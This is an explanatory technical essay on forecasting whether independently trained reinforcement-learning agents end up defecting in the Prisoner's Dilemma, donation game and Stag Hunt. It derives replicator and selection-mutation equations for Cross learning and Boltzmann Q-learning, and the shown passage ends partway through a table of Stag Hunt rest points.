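# Using Replicator Dynamics to Predict Defection Among Independently Trained AI Agents

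## The question, the games and the learning rules

The replicator equation is a differential equation from evolutionary game theory, which studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes as the more successful ones spread. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978 as a model of selection, and researchers now also use it in machine learning. When several artificial agents learn at the same time by trial and error, each from its own rewards, their average behaviour often follows the replicator equation or a close variant. Researchers can therefore sometimes predict how a group of learners' behaviour will change without running the training.

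Companies and individuals increasingly hand decisions to software agents, and agents with different owners have no shared reward to keep them cooperating. The question is whether we can predict from the payoffs and the learning rules that these agents will end up defecting on one another. Most research on cooperation concerns natural selection or imitation, and Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a mechanism's success in those settings does not show that individuals can learn to cooperate from their own experience.

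### Three games

The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

In the donation game, cooperating means incurring a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b > c > 0. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. In the Stag Hunt, the cooperative choice is to hunt stag, which yields 4 if the other player does the same and 1 if not. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other player does.

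| Payoff to a player when | Prisoner's Dilemma | Donation game | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 3 | b − c | 4 |
| only this player cooperates | 0 | −c | 1 |
| only the other cooperates | 5 | b | 3 |
| neither cooperates | 1 | 0 | 3 |

An action is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the other player does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) checks this for these payoffs by holding the other player's action fixed and comparing the options. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so defection is dominant. It is also dominant in the donation game, where it always yields exactly c more than cooperation. Because the gain from defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, no choice of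 b and c turns one game into the other. The Stag Hunt has no dominant action, since stag is better against a stag hunter and hare is better against a hare hunter.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the one-shot donation game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a player who switches to defection earns 5 instead of 3. The Stag Hunt has three equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 2/3. In the third, hunting stag earns an average of 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3, the same as hunting hare, so neither player can gain by changing.

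A Nash equilibrium is a consistency condition, and its definition does not imply that agents will reach one, so the dominance of defection is not enough to forecast it. In the Stag Hunt, which has more than one equilibrium, the condition does not identify a single outcome. The agents may never see the payoff table, only the rewards that follow their own actions, so the outcome depends on how they respond to those rewards.

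### How the agents learn

A reinforcement learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A one-shot game has a single state, so a policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma is just one number, the probability of cooperating. The learner aims for a high total of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its value, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

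Q-learning is the standard example of such a rule. The agent keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, a running estimate of what the action is worth in the long run. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it revises the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to its old estimate. Suppose the estimate for defecting is 2, α is 0.1 and γ is 0. If the agent defects and receives a reward of 5, the estimate rises to 2.3. The estimate for cooperating does not change, because the agent did not try it.

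An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover a better one, so it has to explore. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two common ways of doing so. Under epsilon-greedy exploration the agent takes the best-looking action except for a fraction ε of the time, when it picks at random among all n actions:

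P(best-looking action) = 1 − ε + ε/n

Under Boltzmann exploration the probabilities rise smoothly with the Q-values, and a temperature τ sets how sharply:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), where the sum runs over all actions b

Epsilon-greedy behaviour depends only on which action has the higher estimated value, and it jumps when the order changes. Boltzmann behaviour also depends on the size of the gap between the estimates. If a partner cooperates half the time, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3. An agent that has learned these values correctly defects 95% of the time under epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. Under Boltzmann exploration, it defects 82% of the time at τ = 1 and 57% at τ = 5. If the estimates were instead 1.5 and 1.6, the epsilon-greedy agent would still defect 95% of the time, but the Boltzmann agent at τ = 1 would defect about 52% of the time.

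Agents that apply a rule like this and treat the other agents as part of the environment are called independent learners. This approach is popular because it needs no information about the other agents, and adding more agents takes little extra computation. In joint-action learning, the alternative, each agent estimates the others' policies. This requires observing their actions, and the complexity grows exponentially with the number of agents.

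### The replicator equation

Picture a very large population in which every individual always plays the same action and individuals meet at random. Let xᵢ be the share that plays action i, and let A be the payoff table. Then (Ax)ᵢ is what action i earns on average, and x·Ax is what the population earns on average. The replicator equation is:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax ]

An action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the current average payoff. The factor xᵢ also makes growth proportional to the action's current share, so an action that nobody plays stays at zero however well it would have done.

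In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 1 + 4x, where x is the share of cooperators. At x = 0.5, a cooperator earns 1.5, a defector earns 3, and the population average is 2.25, so the share of cooperators changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375. In general, dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is negative for every mixture of cooperators and defectors.

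For two distinct players, each has its own set of shares, and each player's payoffs depend on the other's:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [ (xB)ⱼ − x·By ]

Here x and y are the two players' shares, and A and B are their payoff tables.

Bloembergen and colleagues give two readings of a "share" in a game with only two players. In the first, each player stands for a population, and the share is the fraction of individuals of a given type. In the second, each player is a single agent, the share is the probability that it chooses a given action, and the equation describes how its policy changes as it learns. The arithmetic is the same whether a cooperating share of 0.3 means 300,000 unconditional cooperators in a population of a million or one agent that cooperates 30% of the time.

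The population and learning readings of the replicator equation rest on different assumptions. The population reading requires either an infinitely large population or shares that are averages over many populations, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. The learning reading requires a learning rule that approximates the equation when its steps are small, and not every rule does. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) gave conditions under which one family of rules qualifies. The simplest case is Cross learning, which raises the probability of the action just taken in proportion to the reward it earned.

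### Where the equation leads

A rest point is a state that does not change under the equation. It is stable if nearby paths return to it. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this asymptotic stability, and require both that paths starting close enough to the point stay close and that they eventually converge to it. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which paths lead to it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why stability has to be part of the definition. Universal cooperation is a rest point because there are no defectors whose share could grow, but it is unstable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, if any small fraction of defectors is added, the population moves to universal defection, whose basin of attraction includes every state with at least one defector. More generally, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, and every stable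 rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If each player would strictly lose by deviating, the equilibrium is also asymptotically stable. The converses fail, so a list of rest points is not enough to forecast the outcome.

In the Stag Hunt, the outcome depends on the initial share of stag hunters. The one-population equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2), where x is the share of stag hunters. If x starts below 2/3, it falls to zero, so a population that begins evenly split ends up hunting hare. If x starts above 2/3, it rises to one. The point x = 2/3 is an unstable rest point that separates the two basins.

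Two learning agents may not behave like a single population with the same average. Suppose the first agent initially hunts stag with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4. Their average is 0.65, just under the border of 2/3, so a single population starting there would move to hare. The two-player equation leads to stag instead. The second agent's partner usually hunts stag, so the second agent moves towards stag faster than the first moves away from it. When the second agent's probability reaches 2/3, the first agent's is still about 0.81, and both rise from then on. The equations agree exactly only when the two agents start from the same probability.

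### Two meanings of "independently trained"

People use the phrase "independently trained" for two situations, and the equation means something different in each.

In the first case, the agents learn at the same time and against each other, each for its own reward, like two pricing programs that keep adjusting to the same market. A share is then an agent's probability of choosing an action, time is measured in learning updates, and a solution of the equation is an approximate forecast of the training run. A rest point corresponds to a run that has converged.

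In the second, developers train their agents apart, perhaps against simulated partners or copies of the same agent, and the finished agents meet in deployment. Their policies are already fixed, so predicting a single encounter doesn't require a differential equation. If one agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25, the whole forecast for that pair is their average payoffs over the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which are 1.375 for the first and 2.625 for the second. For agents with more complex policies, one has to measure the averages by having agents from separate training runs play each other, because an agent can score well with familiar training partners by relying on conventions that strangers do not share.

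The replicator equation applies to the second situation only if something changes which agents are in use, for example if operators drop agents that earn little and adopt ones that earn more. The "actions" in the payoff table are then whole trained policies, a share is the fraction of deployed agents that run a given policy, and time is measured in rounds of replacement. Whether operators actually switch in proportion to payoffs is an empirical question.

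When agents learn simultaneously, each agent's effective environment changes as the others learn. This problem, called non-stationarity, does not arise against fixed opponents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) formalizes how an agent's expected return can shift while its own policy stays the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 5 against a partner who always cooperates and 1 against a partner who always defects, so its value falls as the partner learns to defect. Defection is always the better action, but a learner compares estimates it formed at different times. If an agent last tried cooperating when its partner still cooperated, and has since defected against a defector, it may estimate the value of cooperation at near 3 and defection at near 1. In the Stag Hunt, the better action itself changes when the partner's probability of hunting stag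 crosses 2/3.

The guarantees for single-agent learning do not hold when several agents learn at once. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and its learning rate shrinks towards zero. Their proof assumes that, for a given action in a given state, the probabilities of each reward and next state stay fixed. When the other agents are learning, those probabilities drift, so the theorem no longer applies.

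Losing a guarantee is not the same as failing, and Bloembergen and colleagues note that independent learners have done well in many multi-agent settings. The replicator equation also gets round part of the problem. It treats the policies of all the agents together as the state of one system, and the law of motion of that system stays fixed even though each agent's own environment does not. How well that law describes real learners is a separate matter, and a forecast has to take it up along the way:

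1. Write down the payoffs the agents actually receive, and find the dominant actions and Nash equilibria.
2. Decide whether the agents will learn against each other or meet with fixed policies, and read the shares accordingly.
3. Write the replicator equation for the game, find its rest points, check which are stable, and locate the starting point in one of the basins of attraction.
4. Compare the equation with the learning algorithm, including its exploration rule and the size of its steps, and change the equation where the two disagree.
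5. Add whatever the one-shot game leaves out, such as memory of earlier rounds, surroundings that change with the agents' behaviour, or a choice of partner.
6. Estimate how far chance and differences between the learners could carry them from the average path.
7. Run the actual agents, or a smaller version of them, and compare the result with the forecast before relying on it.

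## Deriving the forecast for the simplest learner

Cross learning, which John Cross proposed in 1973, is the easiest rule to connect to the replicator equation. The agent keeps no estimates of what its actions are worth. It keeps only a policy, and each reward changes that policy directly. After taking action j and receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, the agent makes these changes:

xⱼ ← xⱼ + α r (1 − xⱼ)

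xᵢ ← xᵢ − α r xᵢ, for every other action i

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i and α is the step size. If an agent with α = 0.1 cooperates with probability 0.9, that probability rises to 0.906 when it cooperates and receives 0.6, and falls to 0.81 when it defects and receives 1. Every positive reward makes the action that earned it more likely, even when another action would have earned more. A worse action becomes less likely over time only because the better one earns larger rewards and so gains more probability each time the agent tries it.

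### From one update to the equation

Bloembergen and colleagues set out the argument that Börgers and Sarin used. Let Eᵢ be the average reward for action i against the partner's current policy. The probability of action i can change in two ways.

With probability xᵢ the agent takes action i, and xᵢ then rises by α Eᵢ (1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it takes some other action j, and xᵢ then falls by α Eⱼ xᵢ on average. Weighting each change by its probability and adding them up gives the expected change in one round:

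E[Δxᵢ] = α xᵢ Eᵢ (1 − xᵢ) − α Σ xⱼ Eⱼ xᵢ, where the sum runs over the other actions

Both terms contain α xᵢ, so it comes out as a factor:

E[Δxᵢ] = α xᵢ [ Eᵢ − xᵢ Eᵢ − Σ xⱼ Eⱼ ]

The last two terms together are the agent's average reward over all its actions, including i. So the expected change is α xᵢ times the amount by which action i beats the agent's own average. In a two-player game Eᵢ is (Ay)ᵢ, where y is the partner's policy, and the average is x·Ay. If each round counts as α units of time, dividing by α gives:

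dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]

This is the first half of the two-player replicator equation, and the same steps for the partner give the second half.

The formula for the expected change in a single round is exact at any step size. Error enters over several rounds, because each round's expected change depends on the agents' actual policies, while the equation assumes they changed by the average amount in earlier rounds. With small steps this error is very small, because the policies barely move over hundreds of rounds and the randomness of individual rounds largely cancels out.

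Rewards between 0 and 1 guarantee that the probabilities stay valid. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, note that non-negative, bounded rewards are enough if the step size is small. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore make a game with negative payoffs meet this condition. The constant raises Eᵢ and the average equally, so it cancels out of the equation.

### How long defection takes

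In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing the payoffs by 5 gives 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.9 and use a step size of 0.001. One agent's next round can go four ways:

| Outcome | Probability | Agent's reward | Change in its probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 0.81 | 0.6 | +0.00006 |
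| only this agent cooperates | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| only the partner cooperates | 0.09 | 1 | −0.0009 |
| both defect | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.00018 |

In 81% of rounds the agent becomes slightly more cooperative. But a successful defection moves it fifteen times as far as a round of mutual cooperation does, so its probability of cooperating changes by −0.0000342 per round on average. In the replicator equation, when both agents cooperate with probability x, the rate of change is −x(1 − x)(1 + x) with the original payoffs and a fifth of that with the rescaled ones. At x = 0.9, the rescaled rate is −0.0342 per unit of time, which matches the average change per round if each round counts as 0.001 units of time.

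In the equation's exact solution, x/√(1 − x²) shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/5). This quantity is 2.065 at x = 0.9 and 0.1005 at x = 0.1, so x takes 5 × ln(2.065/0.1005), or about 15 units of time, to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. At a step size of 0.001, that is about 15,000 rounds. These figures are an illustration calculated from the equation, not measurements of a training run.

The first part of the fall, from 0.9 to 0.5, takes about 6.4 units, and the rest takes about 8.7. Starting from 0.99 instead of 0.9 adds about 6 units, so near-complete initial cooperation delays the forecast defection but doesn't prevent it. The number of rounds is inversely proportional to the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the same fall would take about 1,500 rounds, though the equation would describe it less reliably.

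Bloembergen and colleagues compared the equation with simulated pairs of Cross learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They ran the learners with a step size of 0.001 from several starting policies and plotted their paths over the equation's arrows. The learners followed the equation closely in all three games, including Matching Pennies, where the equation's paths loop instead of ending at a stable rest point. This is good evidence for small steps over the length of those runs, but it doesn't show what happens with larger steps or much longer runs.

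### What the theorem guarantees

Börgers and Sarin proved that Cross learning converges to the replicator equation as the step size α goes to zero. Garrido-Merchán states the result for any fixed, finite span of time. Bauer and colleagues prove an explicit version for a rule that becomes Cross learning when an added mutation term is zero. In their version, the agents learn for about T/α rounds, where T is a fixed time. For any fixed tolerance ε, the probability that the agents' policies are then more than ε away from the equation's solution at time T goes to zero as α does.

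The theorem requires T to be chosen before the step size α shrinks, so it does not cover a pair that keeps a fixed step size and learns forever. For the fall from 0.9 to 0.1, T is about 15, and a small enough α makes a large miss as unlikely as one wishes, but the theorem does not give that α.

Bauer and colleagues explain that a stable rest point helps. If the starting policies lie in its basin of attraction, one can choose T large enough for the equation's solution to come close to the rest point, and then α small enough for the learners to come close to it too with high probability. But the finite-time result alone does not imply that they stay there.

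Without a stable rest point, errors can build up. In rock-paper-scissors, the replicator equation's solutions follow closed loops, along which the product of the three probabilities stays constant. When Garrido-Merchán integrated the equation numerically for 50,000 steps, the product drifted by only about 0.015%. A Cross learner follows the equation less accurately. Chance can move it onto another loop, and nothing in the equation moves it back. Bauer and colleagues note that a Cross learner quickly leaves the equation's path in such games but converges to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

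Besides randomness, step size can cause trouble. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three step-by-step models, of biological selection, imitation and online learning. All three approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. With steps of finite size, they can behave very differently from one another and from the equation, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions. A shared limit is therefore weak evidence that two algorithms will end up in the same place.

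### Locking into cooperation by luck

With a fixed step size, a Cross learner can get stuck. An agent that cooperates with probability 1 never defects, so it never receives the reward that would reinforce defection. Pure policies are absorbing, meaning that an agent that reaches one keeps it. An agent can also get stuck without reaching probability 1, because each round of mutual cooperation shrinks both agents' probability of defecting by the same fraction, and this probability can shrink fast enough that they never defect again.

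The size of this risk follows from the update rule. If both agents start at 0.9 and cooperate in every round, their probability of defecting after n rounds is 0.1 × (1 − 0.6α)ⁿ. Multiplying together the chances that both cooperate in each round gives the probability that neither ever defects:

| Step size α | Probability that neither agent ever defects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.001 | less than 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

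With a step size of 1, which is Cross's original rule, most pairs that start at 0.9 cooperate forever, although the equation leads to defection. The total chance of locking into cooperation is somewhat higher than the table shows, because a pair can sometimes recover from a defection.

An agent's chance of becoming a permanent cooperator also has an upper limit. Because defection is dominant, its expected probability of cooperating never rises from one round to the next, so the chance is at most its current probability of cooperating. Once that probability has fallen to 0.1, for example, the chance is at most 10%. The theorem implies that with small steps both agents' probabilities very likely fall far below 0.1, so the chance of permanent cooperation goes to zero with the step size.

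A single learner facing fixed odds has the same problem. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, studied the Cross update for an agent choosing between two options that each pay off with a fixed probability. If the agent starts by choosing the better option with probability x, and the worse one pays off with probability p, the chance of locking into the worse one is at least (1 − x)^(1/(pα)), where α is the fixed step size. For x = 0.5 and p = 0.5, this bound is about 6% at α = 0.5 and about one in a million at α = 0.1. The true chance also goes to zero as α does.

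Lamberton and colleagues also explain why the equation does not predict this. A random process usually does not stay at an unstable rest point, because noise pushes it away. But at a pure policy the noise vanishes, since the agent always does the same thing. Reducing the step size during training removes the risk only if the reduction is fast enough. With a step size of C/(n + C) in round n, the learner is certain to avoid the worse option only if C is at most 1/p. If the step size shrinks more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/√n, the risk remains.

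Two training runs with the same replicator equation can end differently, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the equation unchanged but changes the odds of getting stuck. If every reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises by 0.2, the 3.3% in the table becomes 7.7%, because each round of mutual cooperation now moves the agents further. The constant also adds a second way to get stuck. An agent that cooperated while the other defected used to receive 0, so it learned nothing from that round and would eventually defect. It now receives 0.2, which reinforces cooperation, so it can end up being exploited permanently.

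Other reinforcement rules avoid these traps. In Erev and Roth's model, an agent adds each reward to a running total for the action that earned it and chooses actions in proportion to their totals. As the totals grow, each new reward has less effect on its choices. Hopkins and Posch show in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that this rule has zero probability of converging to a rest point that is unstable under the replicator equation, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ianni finds in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement* that the replicator equation can approximate reinforcement learning with small error over any length of time near a strict Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection.

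A constant step size, or learning rate, does not always cause lock-in. REINFORCE, a standard method, adjusts a policy in the direction that raises expected reward. In *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, Robertson, Chu and colleagues prove that a single agent using this method keeps trying every action and reaches the best policy at any constant learning rate. Their proof covers one agent in a fixed environment, so it does not show how two such learners would affect each other.

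### Rewards judged against an aspiration

Under Cross learning, any positive reward makes the chosen action more likely. In a more general family of rules, which goes back to the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, the agent compares each reward with an aspiration level. A reward above that level makes the action more likely, and one below it makes the action less likely. Börgers and Sarin found that when their conditions for an exact match with the replicator equation fail, the equation still plays an important part in the limit, along with a second effect they call probability matching.

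Probability matching means choosing an option about as often as it turns out to be right, instead of always choosing the best one. Suppose an agent guesses which of two lights will come on, and the left one comes on 70% of the time. A correct guess moves the probability of that guess a fraction α of the way to 1, and a wrong guess moves it the same fraction of the way to 0. If x is the probability of guessing left, the expected change in x is α(0.7 − x). The agent settles around guessing left 70% of the time and is right in 58% of rounds. Under the replicator equation, it would guess left every time and be right in 70%. The difference comes from the updates after wrong guesses, which push the agent away from whichever guess it makes most.

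This can overturn a forecast of defection. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, analysed a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration of 2. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 on every payoff, and the replicator equation leads to defection. In their model the agent first divides the gap between payoff and aspiration by the largest possible gap. Mutual cooperation then counts as +0.5, exploiting the partner as +1, being exploited as −1 and mutual defection as −0.5. Averaging the four updates when both agents cooperate with probability x gives:

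dx/dt = ½ (1 − x) [ (1 − x)² − 3x² ]

The bracket is zero at x = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37, which is a stable rest point. Mutual defection is no longer a rest point because it gives both agents a payoff below their aspiration level.

The long run is different again, because mutual cooperation is an absorbing state and the only outcome that satisfies both agents. Izquierdo and colleagues began their work after noticing that in some of Macy and Flache's earlier experiments with the model, every run had locked into mutual cooperation. For a pair at 0.37 with a learning rate of 0.5, the chance of starting a run of cooperation that never ends is about 0.15%. That chance is small on any one attempt, but a pair that stays near 0.37 keeps getting new attempts. Slow learners can stay near the rest point for much longer, so for them the average equation is useful for the intermediate period but misleading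 about the final outcome.

The result depends heavily on the aspiration. If it were 0.5, mutual defection would satisfy both agents too and would become a second absorbing state of this kind. If it were 3.5, there would be no such states. If the aspiration is below every payoff, every reward exceeds it and the model reduces to Cross learning. Izquierdo and colleagues also found that occasional mistakes in choosing actions can greatly change the dynamics, so lock-in is a fragile basis for predicting cooperation.

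### Many learners with different policies

A large population of learners is more complicated because its members can hold different policies. In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) derived the replicator continuity equation, which tracks the whole distribution of policies in a population of Cross learners. The ordinary replicator equation is the special case in which every agent starts with the same policy.

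*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) works through a public goods game, a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. If a share ψ of the population cooperates, a defector earns 1.5ψ and a cooperator earns 0.5 less. In the main example, the agents' initial probabilities of defecting are centered on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The population moves to defection, but the path depends on the initial distribution.

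Their equation for the average shows why. An agent that cooperates with probability x changes at a rate of −0.5x(1 − x), which is fastest at x = 0.5 and zero at either extreme. If m is the population's average probability of cooperating and v is the variance, then:

dm/dt = −0.5 [ m(1 − m) − v ]

If every agent cooperates with probability 0.5, the average probability of cooperation falls at a rate of 0.125. If half the agents cooperate with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the average is the same but falls at a rate of 0.045. If half always cooperate and half always defect, it does not fall at all. Hu and colleagues point out that any mixture of pure policies is a steady state for Cross learners, whatever rewards they receive.

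The ordinary replicator equation would predict universal defection for that last population because, when interpreted as a population model, it assumes that defectors multiply at the expense of cooperators. Here, no agents are replaced, and those with pure policies have stopped learning. Forecasting the behavior of a population of learners therefore requires knowing the spread of their policies as well as the average.

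In games with two actions and random matching, the spread affects how fast the average moves but not its direction, as long as some agents are still learning. In the Stag Hunt, the border therefore stays at an average of 2/3. In three-action coordination games, however, Lahkar and Seymour found that the variance of the initial policies affects which equilibrium the population reaches. They also give a two-action game in which the average converges to a mixed equilibrium while the agents' policies remain different. Both actions have the same payoff at that average, so no agent has a reason to change its policy.

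*The dynamics of generalized reinforcement learning* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2014) extends the Cross rule to rewards that can be negative and applies it to rock-paper-scissors. Populations that start near the mixed rest point converge to it under the extended rule, but under the ordinary replicator equation they circle it in the zero-sum version of the game.

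## Adding exploration to the forecast

A Cross learner stops trying the other action once it reaches a pure policy, but a Q-learner with Boltzmann exploration always gives every action some probability, however low the action's Q-value. *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) and *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) derive an equation for such Q-learners, which is the replicator equation with an extra term for exploration. That term changes where the learners settle, and in some games it makes the outcome depend on how much they explored earlier in training.

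### From Q-values to an equation

In a one-shot game, an agent has one Q-value per action. Suppose that at every step each Q-value moves a fraction α of the way towards rᵢ, the average reward that action i currently earns. In continuous time:

dQᵢ/dt = α (rᵢ − Qᵢ)

The derivation's main assumption is that the agent updates the Q-values of all its actions at every step, including actions it did not take. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the action taken, so real learners can deviate from the equation. Hu, Leung and colleagues point out in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (2022) that the assumption is reasonable if agents play many rounds between updates, which is the case Sato and Crutchfield had in mind. The discount factor drops out of the equation because, with a single state, it raises every action's Q-value equally.

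Boltzmann exploration ties the ratio of two probabilities to the gap between two Q-values:

ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/τ

Differentiating this and substituting the first equation gives:

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (α/τ)(rᵢ − rⱼ) − α ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)

The last step is to multiply by xⱼ and add up over all actions j. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero and only the change in xᵢ remains. In a two-player game rᵢ is (Ay)ᵢ, and the result is the selection-mutation equation, in the form that Bloembergen and colleagues use:

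dxᵢ/dt = (α xᵢ/τ) [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ] − α xᵢ [ ln xᵢ − Σ xₖ ln xₖ ]

The first term is the replicator equation, scaled by α/τ. The second term raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones, much as mutation reintroduces types that selection has nearly removed. When an action's probability x is close to zero, selection pushes it down at a rate proportional to x, while the second term pushes it up at a rate proportional to x ln(1/x). The logarithm grows without limit as x shrinks, so the upward push eventually exceeds the downward one. A pure policy is therefore never stable, and the lock-in seen in Cross learners does not occur in this equation.

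Sato and Crutchfield trace the second term to forgetting. Their agents keep a running total of the rewards from each action, and each total fades by a fraction α per step. Without fading, the agents would follow the plain replicator equation, because the gap between the totals would keep growing until it outweighed the randomness in their choices. Fading keeps the gap bounded, so some randomness always remains.

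The equation can also be read as ordinary reward-seeking. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that it is the replicator equation of a modified game in which each agent receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy, −Σ xₖ ln xₖ, measures how unpredictable a policy is. With two actions, it is 0 for a pure policy and 0.69 for even odds. Garrido-Merchán accordingly matches the combination of selection and mutation in biology to entropy-regularized policy updates in machine learning.

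### Quantal response equilibrium

At a rest point where every action has some probability, the two terms cancel for each action, which requires:

xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rₖ/τ)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with actual average rewards in place of Q-values. When it holds for both agents, the pair is at a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who choose better actions more often but not always. Each agent responds to the other's actual policy, with Boltzmann noise. As τ goes to zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and as τ grows, they approach even odds regardless of the payoffs.

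In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 1 + y less than defecting against a partner who cooperates with probability y. If both agents use the same temperature, they settle at the same probability x, which solves:

x = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + x)/τ))

The equation has no closed-form solution for x, but we can find x quickly by putting a guess into the right-hand side and repeating with each result. At τ = 1, a first guess of 0.2 gives 0.231, then 0.226, then 0.227.

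| Temperature τ | Probability of cooperating | Rounds in which both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 5% | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 21% | 2.18 |

The effect of a temperature depends on the size of the payoffs, because only the ratio of payoffs to temperature enters the equation. If every payoff in the game were ten times larger, agents at τ = 1 would cooperate in about one round in 22,000 instead of 23% of rounds.

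At that rest point, the agent cooperates 23% of the time only because Boltzmann exploration sometimes picks the worse action. It correctly values cooperating at 0.68 and defecting at 1.91, so the 23% is noise rather than partial success at cooperating. The agent would cooperate 12% of the time against a partner who always cooperates and 27% against one who always defects, because the gain from defecting is larger against a cooperator.

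The donation game shows this even more clearly. Cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by c, so the rest point is x = 1/(1 + exp(c/τ)), which does not depend on the partner's benefit b. With c = 1 and τ = 1, each agent cooperates 27% of the time whether its partner gains 3 or 300.

The residual cooperation raises both agents' payoffs from 1 under mutual defection to 1.63 at τ = 1. It continues after training if the deployed agents keep choosing actions with the Boltzmann probabilities, which *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) treats as the learned policy. If the operator switches exploration off after training, the agents always take the action with the higher Q-value, which is defection.

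The donation game also shows how fast agents approach the rest point. The log-odds of cooperation, ln(x/(1 − x)), move towards −c/τ, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt). With c = 1, τ = 1 and α = 0.1, an agent that starts at a 0.9 probability of cooperating falls to 0.5 in about 12 steps. An agent that starts at 0.99 takes only about 17. Each step updates every Q-value, so if a step stands for many rounds of play, the number of rounds is correspondingly larger.

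### Sudden collapse in the Stag Hunt

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the temperature moves the single rest point smoothly, and restoring the old temperature restores the old behaviour. The Stag Hunt is different because it can have several rest points. Hunting stag earns 3y − 2 more than hunting hare when the partner hunts stag with probability y. For two agents with the same temperature, the rest points therefore solve:

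ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3x − 2)/τ

At low temperatures there are three solutions. Two are stable, and the unstable one between them separates their basins of attraction for pairs that start with equal probabilities.

| Temperature τ | Stable, mostly stag | Unstable border | Stable, mostly hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.69 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.73 | 0.00005 |
| 0.3 | 0.938 | 0.81 | 0.0013 |
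| 0.33 | none | none | 0.0024 |
| 1 | none | none | 0.20 |

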